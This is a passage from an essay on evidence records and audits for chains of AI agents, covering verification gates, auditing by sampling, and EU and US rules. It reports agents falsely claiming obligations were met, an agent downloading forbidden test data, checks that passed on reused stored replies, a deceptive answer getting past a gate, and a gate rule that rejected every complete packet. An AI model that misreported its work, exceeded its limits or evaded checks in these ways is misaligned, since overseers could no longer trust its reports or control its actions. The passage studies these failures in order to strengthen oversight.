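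In one test, Phi-4 had to choose an action and cite the policies behind it in five scenarios, each run three times. With ordinary document search, it chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited documents that had no authority over the decision, such as a research note. When MATRIX checked the tasks that a planning step had flagged as consequential, Phi-4 chose the expected action in all 15 runs and made no improper citations. Scoring only the actions would not have shown this difference.

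When MATRIX checked every task, the number of clean runs fell to 13. The model twice accepted an irrelevant exception, and MATRIX recorded the mistake accurately. Excluding the shared planning step, ordinary search used 15 model calls, selective checking used 21, and checking everything used 26. Because the checks added model calls, some of the improvement may come from the model rereading the documents rather than from the software.

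Another test had an agent approve a new vendor, which involved six obligations. The agent reviewed its own plan correctly, then reported that it had met all six, although the evidence for one was missing. Without MATRIX, the agent accepted its own report and closed the case in all three runs. MATRIX kept the case open and listed the unmet obligation. In a follow-up test, MATRIX requested the missing evidence, checked the new attempt and closed the case, keeping the failed attempt on file. Salas had created the gap in the evidence deliberately, so this shows that MATRIX enforces its rule, but not how often agents make false reports.

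A gate of this kind can still be bypassed. In a separate experimental version, a revised answer from the model skipped the final program check, and the system approved two of three deceptive runs. Salas changed the software to always recalculate the verdict from the evidence.

MATRIX had a completeness rule that listed the kinds of policy document a packet must contain before the model could make a decision. In tests on Salas's own packets, MATRIX stopped all 12 runs where a required kind of document was missing, while Phi-4 never asked for help in those runs. MATRIX raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete packets.

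Salas then used separate AI sessions to prepare 30 new packets and other sessions, which hadn't seen the rule, to judge which were complete. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete packets but also all 7 complete ones, the same result as a program that refuses everything. After an attempted repair, the rule still admitted only 3 of 20 complete packets.

The packets came from other AI sessions rather than other people, so the test was less demanding than real use would be. The developer of a pump gate should therefore also collect complete records from other companies' agents and check that the gate accepts them. Testing only on faulty records would never reveal that the gate rejects complete ones.

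### When a source changes

A record can be accurate and still support a conclusion that is no longer true. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes stored beliefs that remain correctly linked to their original sources after newer records have withdrawn the content. An agent that follows such a link will find that the source supports the belief, so it also has to check for newer records to discover the change.

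Ordinary similarity search can return outdated information, and did so 53% of the time in *StaleBench* (2026). *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) uses a program to remove facts that newer ones have replaced. Its searches took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for systems that used a model to rerank or verify the results. The program can remove a fact only if the system has already received the replacement.

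Sources can also change after the gate has accepted a conclusion. When the December edition of the recall register comes out, software can follow the dependency links forward from the September copy to the search summary, the analysis agent's conclusion and the final report. The software would mark "There is no open safety recall for pump P-100" for rechecking. The narrower claim about the first 80 entries would remain valid because it concerns only the September edition.

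Salas measured how much work this can save. After an agent had completed the six vendor tasks, a new privacy policy changed the evidence required for one of them. In each of three runs, the system without dependency links redid all six tasks, while MATRIX redid only one. Both systems ended up following the new policy. Salas told both systems about the policy change, so the test did not measure whether they would have noticed it. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) reports a similar benefit for documents that agents write in stages. A change in one branch left the work in unrelated branches unchanged.

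Cho and Gupta explain when selective rechecking is worthwhile, using a hypothetical procedure for processing invoices. The procedure has passed 12 checks, and a new version of the tax software affects 3 of them. If each check costs $k$, repeating only those 3 saves $9k$. Finding out which checks depend on the tax software costs $h$, so the net saving is

$$9k - h$$

The net saving is negative if mapping the dependencies takes more work than nine checks. An incomplete map is more dangerous than one that takes too much work to make. In another of the paper's examples, a backup test confirms that a file exists and that its checksum is correct. A database upgrade leaves both results intact but makes the backup impossible to restore. Software would keep the old approval because nobody listed restoration as a dependency. Redoing every check is safer unless the developer trusts the map.

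### Thresholds and redoing the work

How certain the gate should be depends on the cost of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for an agent that can either act on its own answer or pass the decision to a person. Let $c_e$ be the cost of escalating and $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If the agent's probability estimates are accurate, it should act only when the probability that it is right is at least

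$$1 - \frac{c_e}{c_w}$$

If an error is twice as bad as escalating, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if an error is ten times as bad, and to 99% if it is 100 times as bad. At the 90% threshold, two independent sources would be enough in the earlier example, at 94%, but two copies of one source, at 80%, would not. An agent that mistook the copies for independent sources would act when it should escalate.

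Models do not apply a consistent threshold of their own when deciding whether to act on a prediction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, but not how bad an error or an escalation would be, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. The models' implied estimates of their own average accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, it chose the option with the lower expected loss 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A program that has the probability and both losses can compare the options without error.

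However, few evidence records contain a tested probability, so the operator can instead set requirements for individual fields. For example, a hospital might require a complete search of a register edition published within the last day, and recheck everything else. A hobbyist's software might accept 80 entries from September as long as the answer includes the qualification.

Sometimes it is better for the downstream agent to repeat the work than to examine the record. The pump register has only six pages, and reading the current edition would answer the question more directly than inspecting the September search. Repeating the work makes less sense if the original task took hours or the sources have since disappeared. It is also a weak check if the second agent uses the same model and search index, because that agent may make the same mistake. Even then, the record contains the exact query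 and lists what the first agent left unread, so the second agent can start with the unread material.

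## How an auditor checks a chain of agents

An auditor from outside the chain checks afterward whether an operator's records can be trusted in general, whereas a gate judges a single conclusion while the chain waits. Suppose the runtime in the invented pump example counts every entry twice. A search that read 60 of 120 entries would then produce a record of "120 of 120", and the gate would accept it every time. Only someone who compared a batch of records with other evidence would find the fault.

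*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) divides an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. A log can easily omit the context. In the paper's example, the log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and a person had approved the second attempt. Without those events, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy.

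### Fixing the population

An operator can leave out records when an auditor asks for them, so the auditor needs a separate list of runs that the operator cannot shorten. This list could come from an outside log that registers each run when it starts, like Zhu and Chang's signed list of assignments, or from the model provider's bills.

Another source is the services that the agents call, if those services keep their own records, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Suppose the recall register's server logged 412 pump searches in November and the operator supplies 398 records (invented figures). The auditor should ask about the 14 missing runs before drawing a sample.

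*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small open-source library that links log entries in a hash chain. An auditor's program replays the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred. Replay does not reveal entries missing from the end, so the auditor also needs a later hash from another source, such as the external timestamps the design allows.

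### How many records to read

If a share $p$ of the records is faulty, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no faulty record is $(1-p)^n$, provided the population is much larger than the sample. For a fault rate of 5% and a sample of 59,

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

An auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen records and finds no fault can state with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. If 5% or more of the records were faulty, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would be free of faults. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because at a 5% fault rate, 5.1% of such samples would be free of faults.

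| Fault rate to rule out | Records needed, with no fault found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of records needed is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate if the sample contains no faults. To support a rate below 5%, one fault in the sample raises the number to 93. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because continuing to read records until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

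Random samples often miss rare, serious faults. Suppose 5 of 10,000 runs missed an open recall (invented figures). A random sample of 299 runs has only a 14% chance of including any of the five. The auditor should also take a targeted sample of runs where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. For the pump, these could include every "no open recall" report that a hospital relied on, runs with failed page requests, and the first runs after a change of model. A targeted sample does not give a fault rate for all runs, so the auditor should report the two samples separately.

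### Tracing back and forward

For each sampled run, the auditor starts with a sentence in the final report and follows its claim identifier back through the drafting, analysis and search records to the stored sources. At each handoff, the auditor checks the hash, compares the wording, and looks for an entry explaining any change. In the pump chain, the auditor reaches four pages of the September register and finds that the agent never opened the other two.

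*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a backward trace in a real research project. The system saves every query, report and version of the code, and a separate "audit agent" answers questions about those files. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, the research agent downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. The audit agent traced some stored predictions back to that download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the files from the end of round 5 and reran the work from round 6 with tighter restrictions.

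A forward trace runs from a faulty source, such as a dealer's false notice, to every conclusion that used it, and then to everyone who received the reports. Restoring old files may not repair the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, where an agent keeps and reuses a faulty result, from outside effects that remain after the agent's own files are restored. A hospital's continued use of a pump is an outside effect.

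Forward traces also break when someone pastes a conclusion into an email without its record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, accuracy was only 22% to 24%. Even with a correct attribution, the auditor would not know what the agent had read.

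### Comparing with logs and replaying steps

The auditor next uses the execution log to recalculate every field marked "logged", and compares the log with outside records where they exist. This comparison has to establish what each logged event proves. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to check a live connection to an outside service. All four of its checks passed and it reported success, but the software had reused a stored reply instead of sending a live request.

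Replay means running a step again from its stored inputs. It works for steps that always give the same output for the same input, such as computing a hash, counting register entries, merging two lists or applying the gate's rule. The auditor needs the software version and the rule that were in use at the time. If the result differs from the recorded one, the record is wrong, the software has a fault or an input is missing.

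Steps that use random numbers need more care. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent compared a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. When its usual way of running the problems failed, it ran them one after another with the same seed as the baseline (the number that starts a random sequence). The baseline had started a new sequence for each problem, but the new run used one sequence for all 24, so the two runs received different random numbers. They would have appeared to match in a record that listed only the seed.

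An auditor usually cannot regenerate a model's text exactly. The software normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Switching off this randomness may not be enough, because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which can change how the hardware rounds its calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. The provider may also have updated or retired the model. The auditor therefore takes the stored text as given and replays what the software did with it. Rerunning the model 20 times can show how often it reaches the same conclusion, but not what happened in the original run.

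### Testing with planted faults

To test the gate, the auditor runs records with known faults through a copy of it, such as an inflated count, an outdated edition or a genuine record for a different pump. The test also needs sound records, because the gate may reject some of them if a rule is too strict, like the one in MATRIX.

The auditor can test the reviewers in the same way, by planting faults in the sample they read. The sampling figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault. If they catch only half of the planted faults, a sample of 59 records in which they find no fault supports only a fault rate below about 10%, and the auditor would need 119 records to support a rate below 5%. Even these figures are too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones.

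To test AI auditors, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by their research agent and altered 25 to make the results look better. With the agent's full records, an auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average F1 of 0.965 for finding the altered claims. With the report alone, it scored 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every claim. These scores would not carry over to an ordinary audit, where far fewer than half of the claims would be false.

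Scores were lower on the logs of two other research systems, often because the evidence was hard to find. One altered report gave a data-coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in another file that the summary pointed to. In another case, where the relevant evidence was spread over several experiments, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the researchers had chosen and tested a model on the same data. Queen and colleagues designed the system that did best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

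### Finding the evidence in a long run

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested how well models find important decisions in another agent's work. Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering. For the first, they removed requirements from a program's documentation, and the model had to identify what was missing. For the second, they planted five changes in each program that altered its behaviour but that the existing tests didn't catch. The third uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model had to identify the decision behind the objection and cite the evidence for it.

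On the real sessions, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 34–55% of cases when they read the ordinary log. Sun and colleagues then used a program to organise the same log into a graph that groups each request with the actions and replies that followed. Every model improved with the graph, and the range rose to 37–61%.

For three of the models, the average share with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest third. The sessions also differed in content, so length may not explain the whole drop.

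In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision that the user should have heard about. With the ordinary log, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of those sessions, but also 88% of the others. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions with such a decision and 36% of those without one. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, a much more useful separation.

In the two parts where models had to choose which files to read, the relevant code was already in view in 69% to 81% of the failures that Sun and colleagues analysed, so better search would not fix most of them. An evidence record can direct an auditor to the right passage, but the auditor still has to understand why it matters. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, and higher settings or newer models may give better results. Sun and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

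### What human auditors find

No published field trial appears to have tested human auditors on evidence records from a working chain of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit, and Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how auditors use audit trails.

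The closest experiment is a small one by Queen and colleagues. Eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper written by an agent. Four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an audit agent to question, and found an average of 3.5. Because the second group had both, we can't tell how much the records helped and how much the audit agent did. One participant also corrected the audit agent by pointing to a figure that contradicted an error it had reported, and the agent withdrew the finding.

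Other studies give reasons for caution. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is apparently the largest test of people reading full run logs. Its 25 auditors did not do significantly better than chance across 104 audits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A clearer display may not be enough to fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

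An AI model could read the records first and leave the decision to a person. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends giving the model only records it cannot change, and directing the human reviewer to those records instead of the model's summary. In a test in *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined 100 logs from seven agent frameworks. Every finding cited a record that existed, which makes the findings easy to check but does not show that they were right.

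### Signs of a hollow record

A hollow record has every required field but little connection to the work. Some signs of a hollow record appear only when the auditor compares many records, so a gate that checks records one at a time would miss these signs. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, which the auditor should rule out before calling a record hollow.

| Sign | Check | Possible innocent explanation |
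|---|---|---|
| Identical completeness figures, such as "120 of 120" for every query | Recount from the text the model received | The service returns at most 120 results |
| Sources that no agent opened | Search the logs of all agents, including subagents | The agent reused a copy from an earlier run |
| Times that do not fit the log, such as a retrieval after the report was finished | Compare with the service's own log | The two clocks disagree |
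| The same default in every record, such as "contrary evidence: none" | Plant contrary evidence and see whether the entry changes | The searches were all simple and uncontested |
| Checks that pass without any new request | Look for the live request in the log | The task allowed stored replies |

### Reporting by field

A single score for the whole record would hide which parts a reader can rely on. The table shows how an auditor might report a random sample of 59 pump records instead. All the figures are invented.

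| Field | Compared with | Match | Mismatch | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register edition | Stored copy | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Entries examined | Text the model received | 56 | 3 | 0 |
| Source lineage | Stored web pages | 41 | 2 | 16 |
| Agent's reason for stopping | No independent evidence | 0 | 0 | 59 |

The result for the register edition supports a fault rate below 5%. Three of the 59 counts are wrong, so the fault rate for that field could be as high as about 13% at 95% confidence. The lineage result, two faults in 59, is weaker than it looks because nobody stored the pages behind 16 of the records. A downstream operator could keep relying on the edition dates, recount the entries and ask for the missing pages.

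Nian and colleagues propose similar measures for agents' actions. One is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the share of required details included for each logged action. An agent that logs every database call but leaves out the queries would score well on the first and badly on the second. They also grade protection against tampering from 0 (none) to 3 (signed), and suggest that developers publish the answers to six standard questions on an "Auditability Card". They don't say what scores are good enough.

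### Access and retention

For these checks, an auditor needs the independent list of runs, the complete execution logs, stored copies of the sources, and the keys to any encrypted fields. The auditor also needs the old versions of prompts, tools and gate rules, and a copy of the gate for testing. If the operator keeps full logs for only a sample of runs, the auditor cannot draw a random sample from the rest.

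The log should also include approvals. Ojewale and colleagues record who authorised a change, why, and under what conditions, alongside the technical events. If someone had lowered the pump gate's completeness requirement from 100% to 60%, the auditor could see who did it and which reports came after the change. Their trails cover the history of a model and its deployment, so an auditor of a chain would need both these trails and the logs of individual runs.

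When several organisations run parts of a chain, each may have only part of the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping the trail coherent to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot share its raw logs could publish a signed reference to each entry with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. An outside auditor could then confirm that the entries connect, but would still need to see their contents to judge them.

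Ojewale and colleagues leave open how long operators should keep logs. A sensible minimum is the period in which someone might rely on the conclusion, plus the time needed to raise and investigate a complaint. If a hospital checks its pumps once a year, logs that expire after 30 days would usually be gone before anyone questioned a report. Zhu and Chang measured 9.9 KB per transaction, so the records themselves would take up only about 10 GB for a million transactions, although stored sources and full logs would need far more. Privacy law may require operators to delete personal data sooner. They should then log what they deleted, when and under which rule, so that an auditor does not mistake a lawful deletion for a missing record.

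## Whether to make the record compulsory

An auditor can check only what the operator kept, and operators still largely decide what to keep. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to keep event logs for some systems, but its articles on records do not require an agent to state with each output what it read, in which edition, and how much it left unread. A government or a large customer could demand such a record, though the arguments for requiring one are much stronger for some chains than for others.

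### Reasons for a requirement

The operator of the invented pump chain can easily learn from the runtime log that its search agent read 80 of 120 register entries. A hospital that buys the report would have to repeat the search to find out. If the hospital can't tell a full search from a partial one, it has no reason to pay more for the full one, and an operator that runs full searches has higher costs than competitors that don't.

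Careful operators could send records voluntarily, and buyers might then grow suspicious of operators who sent none. Voluntary records help only if buyers can trust the entries, and an operator can easily enter a false "120 of 120". A rule that penalised false entries would make honest ones more informative.

A record is also worth less when other organisations in the chain don't send one. Suppose five companies each run one agent, and each sends a record 80% of the time, independently of the others (invented figures). The final reader gets an unbroken set of records with probability

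$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A company that raised its own rate to 100% would lift the share of complete sets only to 41%. If all five companies reached 95%, 77% of sets would be complete. A company that runs every agent itself avoids this problem because it can configure one runtime. The argument for a rule is therefore stronger for handoffs between organisations than for handoffs within one.

Shared rules could also reduce the work caused by incompatible formats. If 20 companies send records in their own formats to 30 customers, the customers may need 600 translations in total. With a common format, each of the 50 organisations needs only one, between its own format and the common one. But agreeing on a format takes work that mostly benefits others, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

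The history of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, offers some support to both sides. It became the usual way to do this without any law requiring it. But Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, points out that the protocol has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, although its July 2026 release improved companies' control over which agents may reach which systems. Perhaps companies agreed quickly on connections because each benefited immediately, whereas the benefit of a log often goes to someone else.

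### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. Zhu and Chang's measurements showed that writing a record costs little, but storing sources, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with refused conclusions are expensive. Sauron's checks cost 12 cents per criterion. At that rate, checking a report with 20 claims would cost $2.40, possibly more than producing it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that broad information duties could expose suppliers to a flood of speculative requests. Some might stop offering their products for high-risk uses such as medical treatment, where AI could do much good. The think tank that published the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Such companies have an interest in narrow duties, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its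 contents.

A rule can limit these burdens by requiring the record without requiring anyone to check it with a model. Most of the useful fields are counts and dates that the runtime already has. Schnurr would also limit suppliers' duties to information that the recipient needs for a specific legal obligation. Neither measure reduces delay much. If a gate sends the pump search back for two more pages, the hospital waits a little longer, which matters more in an emergency than in an annual inspection.

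Records can also expose secrets. A law firm's queries may reveal whom its client intends to sue, and a hospital's may reveal a patient's illness. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) calls for privacy-friendly records of what agents do and why. Privacy is easier to protect when recording actions than when recording evidence, because a log can show that an agent sent an email without including the text, but a reader can't check a claim without the passage behind it. Schnurr proposes sorting information by sensitivity. Suppliers would publish general facts, exchange more sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The AI Act does not yet provide a stand-alone legal basis for using a regulator or third party in this way, although a contract could appoint a third party.

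Companies may also fill in compulsory fields without doing the work behind them, a problem Brandes found in online platforms' statements. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies preparing for the AI Act that similarly point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If the runtime fills in the counts, companies have much less opportunity to do this. That does not help with fields that need judgement, such as contrary evidence, so those fields are poor candidates for a legal minimum.

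Even an honest record could make readers too confident. They might think that a record meeting a legal standard means the conclusion is officially approved, although the pump record could contain every compulsory field and still show that two pages were not read. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring the main gap to appear next to the conclusion, such as "based on 80 of 120 entries in the 5 September edition". Readers without a record are not much safer, because "There is no open safety recall" already sounds certain. A pilot could measure whether the record makes readers rely less on unsound conclusions or more on all conclusions.

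The strongest argument against legislating now concerns the record's format. None of the technical formats with a published field list has a standard field for completeness, and MATRIX's completeness rule rejected every complete packet in an outside test. A statute with such a rule would have stopped legitimate work until a legislature amended it. Lawmakers could define only the information that a record must contain and leave the field names to a technical standard, which is easier to revise. But companies would then have to wait for the standard, and late standards have already delayed parts of the AI Act.

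### Alternatives to a record

A regulator could instead test results by asking the chain about pumps whose recall status the regulator already knows and counting the errors. This measures what customers care about and requires no disclosure of sources. It works best for common questions with known answers, and ruling out rare errors would take thousands of such questions. A hospital also could not tell from a good overall score whether the search behind its own report had stopped early.

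Liability gives operators a different incentive. If a company has to pay for harm from a missed recall, it can choose whichever precautions work best, and lawmakers don't need to know what they are. But the injured person has to show what went wrong, and the operator holds the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to keep records, but they can decide what to record.

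Independent rechecking needs no cooperation from the operator, but it makes sense mainly for short searches like the one in the pump register. If the recheck disagrees with the original search, nobody can explain why without knowing which edition each one used. A record therefore makes both liability and rechecking work better, which weakens the case for treating them as substitutes for a record.

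### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the National Law Review describes two groups of these. The first is stand-alone systems in areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

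No high-risk system has to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected, according to the regulation's preamble. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards continues.

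The pump chain would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because looking up a recall for a written report is not one of the listed areas and the chain is not part of a regulated product.

*Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires systems that do qualify to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article names a data source only for remote biometric identification, where a system compares people's faces or other features with a database. Logs for these systems must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data for any search that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

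Even this stricter list is designed for positive results. It does not require the log to record the facts that matter most for a claim like "no open recall": the input data for a search that found nothing, the database's edition, and the share of the database that the system searched.

Event logs may also be too narrow for the purposes of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If regulators accepted this reading, companies would have to record more about how people and systems interact, but they still would not have to record how much of a source an agent had read.

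Article 13 comes closest to serving the purpose of an evidence record. According to RGPD's *Article 13*, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply clear and complete instructions, including, where relevant, how to store and interpret the logs. But these instructions describe the system in general. If a provider warned that its search agent sometimes stops early, the deployer would still not know whether it had done so in a particular run.

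Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* also allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary contract terms. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, suppliers need to provide only what the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the Act does not explicitly require completeness figures, a supplier might refuse to give them.

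Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control. Schnurr notes that this duty can exclude logs held by an outside service that an agent reaches over the internet. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. If a hospital relied on a report for a year, the log behind it could lawfully be deleted halfway through.

The Act already requires one kind of machine-readable metadata. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to add marks that identify AI-generated or manipulated content, although systems on the market before that date had until 2 December. A program could use such a mark to detect that AI had written the pump report, but the mark would give no information about the register behind the report.

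### Sector rules, voluntary guidance and the US accord

*Article 26*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU text, provides that a financial institution meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep many of their business records. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require time-stamped audit trails of entries and changes. These rules help show whether someone altered a record, but they do not require its author to state how much of the available evidence they read.

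The main international and national guidance is voluntary. ISO/IEC 24970, a project on AI system logging, covers how to log events. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, and Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI that January. Private companies don't have to send an evidence record under any of these unless a law or contract makes the guidance binding.

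Six US companies have accepted more specific commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce internal controls, partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

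The published commitments concern models' behaviour and do not mention the evidence behind their conclusions. An auditor might need logs to investigate unexpected access, but those logs need not record which edition of a document an agent read.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Event logs | Sources and versions | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Database named for remote biometric identification; no editions | No |
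| AI Act, Article 13 | Same dates | Instructions for using them | General information about the system | Not for each output |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Same dates for high-risk duties | If needed for compliance | If needed for compliance | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Keep for at least six months | No | No |
| US rules 17a-4 and Part 11 | In force | Changes to records | Not for each claim | No |
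| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary | Its main subject | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| NIST and Singapore | Voluntary | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with dates | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Intelligence Community Directive 206

The US intelligence agencies have much longer experience with compulsory sourcing. Like downstream agents, officials who read an intelligence report have to act on conclusions without having seen all the evidence. A 2004 law made the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responsible for analytic standards, as ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* explains. In October 2007, the office issued Directive 206. According to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, it required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for the significant reporting on which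 an analyst's judgements depended.

A later version, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out the fields in detail. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, an unambiguous identifier, the title, the date, any page number, and the security classification. If a web page's publication date is unknown, the analyst gives the date of access.

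The endnote or the main text must also contain a "source descriptor", a short account of factors that affect the source's quality, such as its age, possible bias or deception, and how the source got its information. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document, and must note and explain any substantial change. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the whole set of sources, covering its weaknesses and whether the sources corroborate or contradict one another.

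These rules would expose two of the three faults in the pump report. An endnote would give the register's September date. Analysts should also cite the most original suitable source, which would lead them from the three web pages to the dealer's notice.

The unread pages could still go unmentioned. Under the directive, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists of sources. They may include optional citations for background reading, but not solely to show the scope of their research. A related directive, ODNI's *ICD 203*, states that analysts should draw on all relevant information available and identify critical gaps. It sets a standard for the research but doesn't give the reader a count to check. The most established precedent for an evidence record therefore covers sources and dates well but completeness poorly.

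The directive handles several practical problems that any rule for AI agents would also face. It applies only to types of report on a central list, which ODNI updates every year from the agencies' nominations. In a crisis, an agency may send a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. If a source may change or disappear, the agency must generally keep a record of it for at least a year. Agencies remove the sourcing before they publish a report, and they may reduce it in less secret versions. An unclassified identifier can stay in, so a reader with the right clearance can still find the source.

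ODNI can issue a separate standard for a new kind of source without rewriting the directive, as it has done for publicly available information. Pangea Research reports that this standard dates from 2017 and that the 2024 revision also covers how analysts document their use of AI tools. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an ODNI official described the revision as the first of several necessary updates.

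Analysts' compliance is harder to establish. ODNI has to monitor compliance and identify areas for improvement, and the agencies report to it on their efforts. The directive gives no compliance rate and does not require ODNI to publish one. An agency can also request an exemption for a whole type of report. The directive therefore shows that a large organisation can write workable sourcing rules and revise them over many years, but not that analysts follow them consistently or that readers make better decisions as a result.

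A compulsory record is also easier to implement inside government than in a commercial chain. One office sets the rules, most readers have security clearance, and agencies keep cited reports in systems that other agencies can search. A pump maker, a software company and a hospital have no shared archive of this kind.

### Choices in drafting a rule

Lawmakers first have to decide who must comply. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control and foreseeability. For evidence records, the principle of control suggests a fairly clear division. The runtime's developer can build in the ability to log the necessary fields. The deployer can switch the logging on and send the record with each conclusion. The tool provider can supply the total number of entries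 and the edition date, which perhaps no one else knows.

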